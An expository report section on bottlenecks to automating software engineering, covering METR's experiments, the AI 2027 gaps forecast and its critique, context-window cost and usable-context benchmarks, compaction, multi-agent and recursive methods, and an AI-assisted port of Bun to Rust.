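### Supplying what is missing

Testing whether a shortage causes failures requires removing it, keeping everything else the same and measuring again. METR did something close to this by varying the number of tokens an agent could use. All the models it studied did better with higher limits, but most stopped improving far below the maximum. Beyond that point, tokens were not the bottleneck, at least in those scaffolds.

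Another METR experiment shows how easily intuition about task difficulty goes wrong. The agent had to find a fact in a collection of research documents. METR made a messier version of the task by replacing informative folder and file names with meaningless ones and no longer naming the report that contained the answer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

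The transcripts suggest why the agent did better. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report", so the agent often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the instructions left out the name, it searched more widely and found the document more often. METR made only about a hundred runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain and some of it may be luck. The experiment also changed the instructions and the file names together. If the transcripts are a good guide, the change in the instructions helped the agent, and the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of messy file names.

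A negative result is harder to interpret, because a second shortage can hide the effect of ending the first. Suppose the agent repairing the retailer's invoices needs both the manual for the company's rule language and the code of the nightly accounting job. With only one of them, it can't produce a correct repair, so someone who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but ten possible shortages have 1,024 combinations.

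### The obstacles in the MIT-led study

Most published lists of bottlenecks rest on much less than this. The best known for software is in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025), by Alex Gu and colleagues, the MIT-led study mentioned earlier. It names nine:

- weak benchmarks
- poor use of programming tools
- poor collaboration with humans
- planning over long stretches of work
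- large code bases and long contexts
- understanding what a code base does and how its parts fit together
- rare languages and specialised libraries
- libraries that change from version to version
- logically complex problems and unfamiliar domains

Gu and colleagues base their list of obstacles on published benchmarks, other teams' studies and their own experience of how models fail, not on experiments that removed the obstacles one by one. The list is good evidence that each problem existed in early 2025, but weak evidence about which one mattered most. It gives research directions but no dates, so it isn't a forecast.

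Some entries make agents fail today, such as a company's language that an agent has never seen. Others, such as weak benchmarks, affect the rate of progress by making it harder for researchers to see what to improve. Several entries also overlap. An agent that understood a code base well would need less of it in its context window and would probably plan better.

### Adding up the gaps

The most explicit attempt to turn such a list into a date is the "benchmarks and gaps" method in *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch wrote for the scenario *AI 2027*. The method estimates when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that a leading AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

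They start from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems that are also part of METR's task set. They estimate when AI will match the best human results on it, and the date they estimated was 2026. Then they identify what such an AI would still lack and estimate how long each gap would take to close at the current rate of progress. Lifland's central estimates, rounded to whole months, were as follows.

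| Gap | What the AI must now be able to do | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Reliably complete projects that take a person about a month | 18 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in large, complicated code bases | 3 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several code bases that depend on each other | 1 |
| Specialisation | Do the particular work of a leading AI company | 2 |
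| Cost and speed | Run in large numbers, far faster than human engineers | 7 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 6 |
| Total | | 43 |

Each row gives the extra time needed after the rows above it, so the estimates already account for progress on vague instructions during the first 18 months. Forty-three months from mid-2026 is early 2030.

Lifland's median from this method was earlier, in 2028, mainly because in the model AI speeds up AI research before the last gap closes. If research ran one and a half times as fast on average, 43 months of progress would take 29 months and end in late 2028. A forecaster could therefore accept every gap in the table and still disagree with Lifland by more than a year.

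In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger titotal mainly criticized how the model handles growth in the time horizon. Both of the forecast's methods use this growth, and it makes up the largest gap here. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. As the previous section showed, the horizon on this curve becomes infinite after a finite time. For a given length of the first doubling, that time is the same whether the horizon starts at one second or one day. titotal objected that a forecast so insensitive to present ability is hardly based on the data, and that the forecasters gave too little justification for the curve.

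Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and revised the model. He defended the accelerating curve on conceptual grounds, arguing that an AI that can work for a year has most of the skills it needs to work for two, so later doublings should be easier. titotal thought people should not base important decisions on the model. Lifland answered that people have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that ignoring a rough forecast usually means relying on an even rougher one.

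titotal is right that the curve does much of the work and that the evidence for it is weak. The other gaps have a similar problem. Nobody had measured how long it takes to get from clear instructions to vague ones, so the six months is a judgment. Writing it down makes the judgment easier to criticise, which is a real advantage over a single guess at the final date, but it doesn't make it a measurement.

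### Where these forecasts go wrong

People often mistake a system's most visible failure for the one holding it back. In late 2023, an obvious failure of GPT-4 was repeating commands that had just failed. Thirteen months later, o1 rarely did this but still failed nearly half of the HCAST tasks. Its most common failure was now abandoning tasks early. This may be a symptom of another problem, since METR found that every model often had difficulty telling whether its solution was correct when it lacked tests or another easy check. An agent that can't tell may well stop too soon, and telling it to keep trying wouldn't necessarily help.

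Forecasters also treat bottlenecks as independent when one advance could end several of them. An example with two gaps shows how much this matters. Suppose each gap is equally likely to take 1, 6 or 36 months, and the second starts closing when the first is closed. The median for each is 6 months. If the same advance determines both, the total is 2, 12 or 72 months, with a median of 12. If they are independent, there are nine equally likely totals:

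$$2,\; 7,\; 7,\; 12,\; 37,\; 37,\; 42,\; 42,\; 72$$

The median is now 37 months, because either gap could be slow. Changing only the assumption about how the gaps are related has moved the date by more than two years. Lifland's gaps had similarly wide ranges, some from about a month to several years, so the simple sum of 43 months is only a guide to what his model does.

Some limits are real but avoidable. The retailer's code doesn't fit in the context window, but an agent can search it and read only what it needs. Computing power may be another example. In 2025 METR expected limits on compute growth to slow the time horizon's growth somewhat, with better algorithms partly compensating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. According to the extracts that thezvi quotes, METR is confident that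 faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Computing power still matters, but progress sped up without faster growth in its supply.

The opposite mistake is to end one bottleneck and forget the next. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how large the difference can be. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by:

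$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/k}$$

With $k$ = 12, an overall speed-up of 1.9 requires $f$ to be only about 0.52. If AI did that half of the work instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to about 2.1, because the other half would take as long as before. The real figures are surely less tidy, but a large gain on one part of a job can leave the total time almost unchanged.

### The search for bottlenecks at Anthropic

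METR's assessment is the most thorough outside search for such limits so far. It ran for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR saw scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and internal documents, and held about 15 interviews. It found no major obstacles over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data, but says it may have missed important bottlenecks.

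This finding concerns what could slow Anthropic's research, and its models may still have weaknesses as software engineers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Human researchers could therefore still be a bottleneck to fully automated research, even if nothing stops them from making fast progress with AI's help.

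Outsiders can't judge how good the search was because the extensive cuts to METR's report included its analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes. METR gave Anthropic the full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on missing evidence. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

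McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, and it would apply most strongly to the evidence a forecaster needs, because a description of what limits progress at Anthropic, or of how the company got past an earlier limit, would also help its competitors.

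Some accounts state METR's finding more strongly than METR does. The Indian Express labels it "No bottlenecks", and thezvi writes that there are no clear bottlenecks. METR says only that it did not see evidence of significant ones, and that it is not confident in this assessment. The finding should make a forecaster less sure that one of these four limits will stop progress at Anthropic by late 2027. It is much weaker support for any particular date, because the public can't see how close the nearest limit is.

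## Context length: its cost, its growth and how much of it models use

Context length is the easiest proposed bottleneck to quantify, because developers publish their models' context window sizes. But the usable context can be much shorter than the published window, and filling the window at every step of a job may cost more than the job is worth.

### Why context is limited

Most language models use earlier text through a mechanism called attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. When an agent reads the line of the retailer's code that applies a tax rate, attention lets it use the line thousands of tokens earlier that set the rate.

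Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head makes about $n^2/2$ comparisons between tokens in a text of $n$ tokens. That is half a million comparisons for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the length, so attention's share rises from a small fraction in short texts to most of the computation in long ones. A model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, each with 64 query heads of dimension 128, uses about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token to apply its weights. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for every earlier token, so it takes as many operations as applying the weights at token 53,000 and nearly 19 times as many at token 1,000,000.

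Memory is the other cost. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new one. The size of this store, the key-value cache, is:

$$M = 2 \cdot L \cdot H \cdot d \cdot b \cdot n$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value, $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads, $d$ their dimension, $b$ the bytes per number and $n$ the number of tokens. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens take about 330 GB, more than twice the size of the model's weights. A server needs a cache like this for each long conversation, and with standard attention it reads the whole cache for every token it generates.

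Developers have several ways to reduce these costs, and nearly all of them give something up.

| Method | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Works through the comparisons in blocks, so the full grid never has to sit in memory | No accuracy, but the number of comparisons stays the same |
| Grouped-query attention | Lets several query heads share one set of keys and values | Some of the variety among heads |
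| Latent attention | Stores keys and values in compressed form | Some detail, and extra computation to expand them |
| Quantisation | Stores each number in one byte or less | Precision |
| Sliding-window attention | Limits most layers to the latest few thousand tokens | Direct access to older text in those layers |
| Sparse attention | Picks out the earlier tokens that seem relevant and compares only those | Any token that the selection wrongly leaves out |
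| Linear attention and state-space layers | Replace the cache with a summary of fixed size | Exact recall of old details |

The model in the example already uses grouped-query attention. If each of its 64 query heads had its own keys and values, a million tokens would take 2.6 TB of memory.

### Windows grew quickly and then stopped

Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists the context windows of OpenAI's early models, starting with 512 tokens for GPT-1 in 2018. Epoch AI collected the windows of 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025. For late 2026, OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's window as 1,050,000 tokens. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* cites Google's model card, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) takes its figure for Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic.

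| Release | Model | Context window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,000,000 |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000 |

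Epoch estimated in 2025 that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10 to 50. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the windows that were among the ten longest when their models came out. Starting from a million tokens in June 2025, that rate gives about 120 million by November 2026, and the low end of the interval gives 26 million. Rickard had proposed that windows double every two years. Starting from the 128,000-token window that GPT-4 later gained in 2023, that rule gives about 360,000 by the same date. The leading developers' windows ended up far below the projection from Epoch's rate and well above the one from Rickard's rule. Most of the growth in Epoch's data came between mid-2023 and mid-2024, and the line fitted across two years did not show how soon that growth ended.

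Million-token windows have since spread, and even Meta's smallest model, Muse Ember, has one (ETV Bharat, *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding*, 2026). Subquadratic is trying to go further with Savant, a model for very long contexts released on 2 December 2026 (Dotson, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, 2026). SnipVote's *SubQSavant* (2026), a machine-written digest, reports that Savant has a window of 4 million tokens and attributes its low price to sparse attention. The size of the window doesn't show that the model can use all of it.

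Cost is one reason context windows stopped growing. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but didn't release it because it was too expensive to run. The size of a released window therefore depends partly on business decisions, which a curve fitted to past window sizes can't predict.

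Prices for long inputs have come down. In August 2025, Anthropic and Google charged twice as much per input token for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro once an input passed 200,000 tokens (Willison, 2025). Anthropic dropped its surcharge on 13 March 2026, cutting the price of a long input to its Sonnet models from $6 to $3 per million tokens (AI Central, *The million token models*). OpenAI still doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra above 272,000 tokens and applies the higher rate to the whole request, so an input of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46.

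An agent's whole context is billed again at every step. At the prices TecAdmin lists for Claude Fable 5.2, 100 steps with 900,000 tokens of context would cost $720 at the full input rate. But most of the text is the same at each step, and as long as the earlier text stays unchanged, the model's developer can reuse its stored keys and values and charge $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. The 100 steps then cost about $25. Reuse doesn't make the first reading cheaper or faster, and AI Central says that reading can take more than two minutes when the window is full.

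### How testers measure usable context

A model's usable context length depends on the task and on how many mistakes the user will accept. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore recommends giving a task, a measure and a threshold with every claim about long context.

In the simplest test, the model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. RULER, a set of tests Nvidia published in 2024, is harder because it hides several facts at once and adds tasks such as following a chain of variables or finding the most frequent words. Cleary's *Do long context windows actually work?* compared RULER with two other tests and found that most models of the time began to get worse between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens.

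NoLiMa, a test from 2025, stops a model from finding the answer by matching words. For example, the text might say that a character lives beside the Brandenburg Gate, while the question asks who has been to Berlin. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites such tests as evidence that models often fail to find a passage that shares few words with the question. This matters for software because a bug report rarely uses the same words as the code that causes the bug.

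Multi-item recall tests add near-copies of the right answer. In MRCR, the most common of these tests, a model reads a long conversation containing several similar passages, such as eight poems on the same subject, and has to reproduce a particular one. BestHub's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which repeats figures from Anthropic, reports that early in 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 25.9% on the eight-passage version at a million tokens. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch post reported 96.3% for the new model on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

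These are the developers' own scores, and the gains have been uneven. BestHub reports 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, while CodingFleet, a company blog, reports only 32.2% for its successor, Opus 4.7. Over a longer period, the improvement is still very large. According to Epoch, the best model of June 2025, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored above 80% on the eight-passage version only at 8,000 tokens. If the two versions of the test are comparable, the length at which the best model passes has grown about a hundredfold in 15 months.

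Epoch measured usable context as the input length at which a model reaches 80% accuracy, averaged over a story comprehension test and the two-passage version of MRCR. Llama 4 Scout, which has a 10-million-token window, reached only 464 tokens. The June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 877,000, but managed only 8,000 with eight similar passages. The estimates are also noisy. Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 25 March in their names scored about 122,500 and 13,600.

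### Tasks beyond finding a passage

A software agent also has to combine pieces of information and keep up with changes, and 2026 models do this much less reliably over long inputs. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on state tracking, in which a model reads a starting state and a long series of changes and then has to give the final state. In one task, balls sit under cups that someone keeps swapping. In another, the model reads some files and a series of edits from a real code base and has to write out a few lines of the final version.

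Five strong models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect at finding facts in 512,000 tokens. But on three of the six state-tracking tasks, which involved cups, piles of coins and a list of market orders, they often did no better than a naive guess. Each change in these tasks is simple, but missing one can make the final answer wrong. Some models worked through the swaps one at a time and ran out of output tokens. In tests on models that reason at length before answering, raising the output limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it further didn't.

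Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, so the test is a good measure of what they can do from the context window alone but says little about coding agents. An agent could write a short script to follow the cups, and it could open a file to see what it contains after 500 edits. The result matters more for information that no program tracks, such as which requests a customer has withdrawn in a later message.

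Difficulty and length also interact. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and made them harder in several ways. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Several did well on the easy versions, but all did far worse as the difficulty rose. A model can therefore score well on one task at a million tokens and fail a harder one at an eighth of that length. Google reported 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon on GraphWalks, where the model follows links between points in a long list, but that result doesn't carry over to every kind of reasoning.

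*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 11 models on questions about sets of ordinary documents. Here, scores also fell, by an average of 23.9 percentage points as the context grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The drop was largest on questions that required combining information from several documents. Even the model that lost least, Qwen3 Next 80B, gave made-up answers about 11% of the time at 200,000 tokens.

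### Length can hurt even when the model finds the facts

Scores may fall on long inputs because models fail to find the information they need. Du and colleagues tested this with short problems that models usually solve, in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They put each problem's facts at the beginning of the input, its question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted only an exact copy as correct.

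Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word when each was padded to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant essays, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Replacing the essays with blank space and putting the facts right next to the question both reduced the drop, but neither eliminated it.

In the strictest version, Du and colleagues blocked the model from attending to the filler, so it used exactly the same tokens as in the short problem, only further apart. With 30,000 blocked tokens in between, Llama's score on programming problems fell from 57.3% to 7.3%, and its score on adding three numbers from a list fell from 97% to 47%. Du and colleagues link this to earlier findings that training leaves models with a positional bias. A model rarely trained on questions so far from the relevant facts may handle the distance badly.

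The effect is well established only for small models. Du and colleagues ran the recitation check on only two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. The larger commercial models, which they tested only with blank filler, lost much less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o dropped 7 points on arithmetic problems and about 3 on programming, while Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on arithmetic. The figures for Claude are hard to use because the rows for two tasks are identical. These results don't justify assuming that a 2026 model loses half its programming ability at 30,000 tokens, and the study is too old to show how much such a model does lose.

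Their remedy was to have the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. On arithmetic problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the score of Mistral 7B, a small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on question-answering tasks from RULER. If models do better with a shorter input even when they can find everything in the long one, a larger window may help less than a better choice of what to put in it.

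### Whether context is the main obstacle

*Why Software Automation Is Hard* bases its case for context on the background knowledge of experienced programmers, who can recall it when they need it without searching. They might know that three colleagues have tried to change a module, with terrible results each time, or that a team will object to an otherwise useful improvement. An agent without this knowledge has to guess. It could ask, but asking about everything would make it too slow to be useful, so the essay argues that wrong guesses are unlikely to go away. Writing the knowledge down would take many millions of words and would still miss whatever people don't realise they know.

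One commenter replied that the same reasoning would make it impossible to replace staff. If all but one of a team's dozen engineers left, their replacements would have no access to old meetings either, and they too would have to choose between making assumptions and constantly interrupting the one who stayed. The author answered that replacing them would be very hard but not impossible, and that most companies in that position would struggle badly, perhaps for two years. The author added that new employees would catch up more easily than current models, because a model's context consists of text, which loses much of what a person knows.

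The commenter also asked how large a window would be enough. The author guessed, "just spitballing", that 10 to 100 million tokens could hold 95 to 99% of the most important context. Epoch reached a similar number by assuming that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day at work and thinks another 60,000, which comes to roughly 35 million a year. If a model has to learn from screenshots instead, a million tokens cover about half an hour.

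The commenter thought that far less would do. He wrote that a million words of notes would let him make good progress in his software job even if he lost his long-term memory every night. Someone objected that a model's context is more like the last million words it happened to write. The reply was that models can already select and summarise their notes. The objector agreed but said they don't do it very well. The commenter then asked for an example of a software project that even a much more capable model couldn't divide into pieces of a million tokens, but nobody in the thread gave one.

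METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers offers some evidence on this dispute. The contractors were far slower on the same problems, so background knowledge helps a lot. They also did much of the work without it, which favours the commenter. But the essay groups together written knowledge that doesn't fit in the context window and knowledge that nobody wrote down. A larger window helps only with the first.

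Window size has also not been the main limit on agents so far. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both had windows of 200,000 tokens, yet o3's time horizon was nearly three times as long as o1's. Epoch's estimate of usable context rose sixfold from o1 to o3, from about 20,000 tokens to 126,000. This fits the idea that how well a model uses its context matters more than how much it can hold, although comparing two models can't separate this effect from OpenAI's other improvements. METR's tasks are also a weak test of the essay's argument because, as Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out, they tend to be self-contained, whereas real software work depends on outside context. Time horizons could keep growing even if the problem the essay describes gets no better.

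### Which measure to extend

The context window is the easiest of these measures to extend and the worst guide to what agents will be able to do. Leading developers have barely extended it since 2024, while the length over which their models can reliably find a passage has grown enormously. It is mainly useful as an upper limit on usable context.

Usable context is closer to what a forecaster needs, but no published series is good enough to forecast a date from. Epoch estimated 3,000-fold annual growth for 2025, with a 90% interval from 200 to 20,000. If usable context had grown even 200-fold a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 877,000 tokens in June 2025, models could have used all 20 million tokens of the retailer's code at once by January 2026. That didn't happen because growth reached the ceiling.

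A million tokens of input costs $20 with GPT-6 Astra and 10 cents with Muse Ember. The difference means little unless both models can do the job, so the price per token is less useful than the price of reaching a given accuracy at a given context length.

A forecaster should therefore extrapolate usable context, measured on a task taken from the work in question with a fixed pass mark. For the retailer, the task might be to find all the code that a change to the shared date function would break, with a pass mark of 80%. The best models can now use almost the whole window to find a passage, so further growth in usable context for that task depends on larger windows and lower prices. When models must track many changes without tools, the usable length is much shorter than the window, and a larger window wouldn't help. A date based on either length also assumes that the agent has to hold the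 material in context, which a good search can make unnecessary.

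## Working on projects larger than the context window

The retailer's code base is 20 million tokens long, about 20 times the context window that leading developers offer. Agents can still work on it because they rarely need all of it at once. They search, summarise, take notes, split the work among several agents, or write programs that call a model on each part of the input in turn. Each of these methods leaves some information out of the context window, and the agent can fail when it needs that information.

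### Searching the files

An agent looking for the invoice bug starts by listing the folders and searching the code for a term such as "tax_rate". It opens two or three of the matching files and follows the functions they call. Every result goes into the context window, so a search that is too broad soon fills it. A search that is too narrow misses files, and the agent has no sign that it missed them. The change to the shared date function could break the nightly accounting job if the search missed that job's code.

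Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave coding agents the same material either in the prompt or in a file they could search. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.1 answered 12% of questions about code bases of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens correctly with the material in the prompt and 62% with it in a file. The average cost fell from $2.03 to $1.25 with the file. Part of the gain in accuracy came from inputs too long for the prompt.

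The gain was smaller on OOLONG, where the agent has to sort nearly every entry in a 131,000-token input into categories before it can answer. Claude Code's score rose from 40% to 48%, but the score of Qwen3-Coder, an open model running in a scaffold called OpenCode, fell from 36% to 24% with the file. Searching works well when the answer is in a few places, but it can't reduce how much the agent has to read when the answer depends on every line.

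### Compaction

Even a careful agent eventually fills its context window. The scaffold then has the model summarise its work, discards the conversation and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. A milder method removes only old tool results, such as the contents of files. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) calls this one of the safest ways to free up space, because the agent can open the files again. Compaction also removes the user's instructions and the agent's reasons for its decisions, which may not exist anywhere else.

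In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run of each task and had a model summarise its history in about a tenth of the length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many steps as the original run had left. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarising models, and 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5. When a summary omitted progress, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps. It was more likely to stop early when a summary presented a guess as a finding.

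These scores probably overstate the harm from compaction. An agent that has solved a task three times can still fail the fourth time, and the step limit left few steps to recover. The coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, far too short to need compaction in practice.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on longer jobs, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lower limit and at most about twice at the higher one. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on reproducing papers when compaction began at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or more. The study used few tasks and ran each twice,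 so it could have missed a modest effect on the other models.

Compaction did remove rules. In the program-rebuilding jobs, the first message gave the agent three rules: not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of these, and the tenth left out about two. In real sessions with users, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. If someone had told the retailer's agent not to touch invoices already issued, compaction could easily have deleted that instruction without lowering the score on any test.

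Scaffolds can protect some instructions by keeping them word for word instead of summarizing them. The scaffold in *AutoCompact* (2026) does this with the original task and lets a trained agent decide when to compact, for example after it has found a bug's cause and before it writes the fix. Pass rates fell when the researchers ignored the agent's requests to compact, so clearing out old material at a good moment seems to help. *CompactionRL* (2026) found that changing only the model that writes the summary made a large difference to task success. Developers can train models to write better summaries, so forecasters shouldn't treat today's losses from compaction as fixed.

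### Notes on disk

Agents can also write plans, findings and failed attempts to files, then read them after compaction or in a new session. Anything an agent doesn't think worth recording is lost, and a correct note can become misleading when the code changes.

Edited code also preserves progress. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the agent the code without the history or a summary. When the agent started from code as it stood three quarters of the way through a successful run, it fixed 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 15.6% when it started from the original code. Adding a summary raised the rate to 86.1%. The code doesn't show which alternatives the agent rejected or what it planned to do next.

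In web research, findings exist mostly in the conversation. The success rate was 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through.

Keeping a complete record isn't enough either. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction. When the task was reproducing papers, this made little difference to the two models with million-token windows, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score dropped from 0.38 to about 0.24.

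### Separate agents

A lead agent can divide a job among other agents, each with its own context window, and read only their reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 leading several Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal research test.

Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Much of the multi-agent system's gain may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

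The other agents have only the information the lead agent gives them. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one agent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In June 2025, Anthropic thought most coding had too few independent parts for dividing work among agents. Within a year, engineers had used this method on two large programming projects.

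### Calling the model on parts of the input

Zhang and colleagues proposed Recursive Language Models, in which a model writes a program to process its own input:

1. The scaffold stores the input as a variable and tells the model its length, how it begins and how to access it.
2. The model writes code to look at samples and split the input into parts.
3. The code calls a model on each part and stores the answers in other variables.
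4. The main model sees shortened printouts of the results and writes more code until it has a final answer.

Because a loop makes the calls, the main model can have thousands of entries checked without writing out thousands of requests. It never reads most of the input, and each call receives only its own part, so a bad split can put related facts in different calls.

The table shows GPT-5's percentage scores with different methods, and the average cost per task where Zhang and colleagues report it. Questions in OOLONG-Pairs are about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the input's length.

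| Method | Code questions (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6 to 11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input in the prompt | 24 ($0.13) | 0 | 44 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 58 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Input in a file, with OpenCode | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive calls | 62 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56 ($0.43) | 58 ($0.33) |

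The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, wrote the summaries, while GPT-5-mini handled the recursive calls. Searching a file did slightly better than recursion on the code and research questions. Recursion was far ahead only on OOLONG-Pairs. The inputs there fit easily into GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, so recursion helped by making up for GPT-5's poor use of long inputs.

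The benefit also depends on the model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two open models and 20 questions per test. On OOLONG, recursion lowered Kimi K2's score from 86.6% to 60.0% and raised DeepSeek v3.2's from 0% to 42.1%. DeepSeek's zero is misleading, because it had found answers but written them in the wrong format. On a simple search for a hidden number, recursion increased DeepSeek's time from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds and cut its accuracy from 100% to 85%. A second level of recursion increased the time to 344.5 seconds and lowered accuracy to 70%. In one answer, the model listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics instead of using the text.

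### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that combined several of these methods. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He wrote it in Zig, where programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026, Sumner moved Bun to Rust in 11 days, using an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 and about 50 Claude Code workflows, which are scripted loops of agents. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so this is the company's account of its own product.

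The Zig source had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At ten tokens a line, that is about 5.4 million tokens, more than five times a million-token window. But the code was in 1,448 files, which averaged 370 lines or 3,700 tokens, so an agent could easily read one file along with the rules for translating it. Sumner organised the work in stages:

1. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. Agents then examined every field of every data structure to work out how long its memory had to last, and saved the answers in a shared table.
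2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. Agents translated the remaining files. One wrote the Rust code, two looked for faults and another applied the corrections. At peak, 64 agents were working in four copies of the repository.
4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which agents divided up by package.
5. Agents got the basic commands working and then fixed failing tests, first on one machine and then on six platforms.

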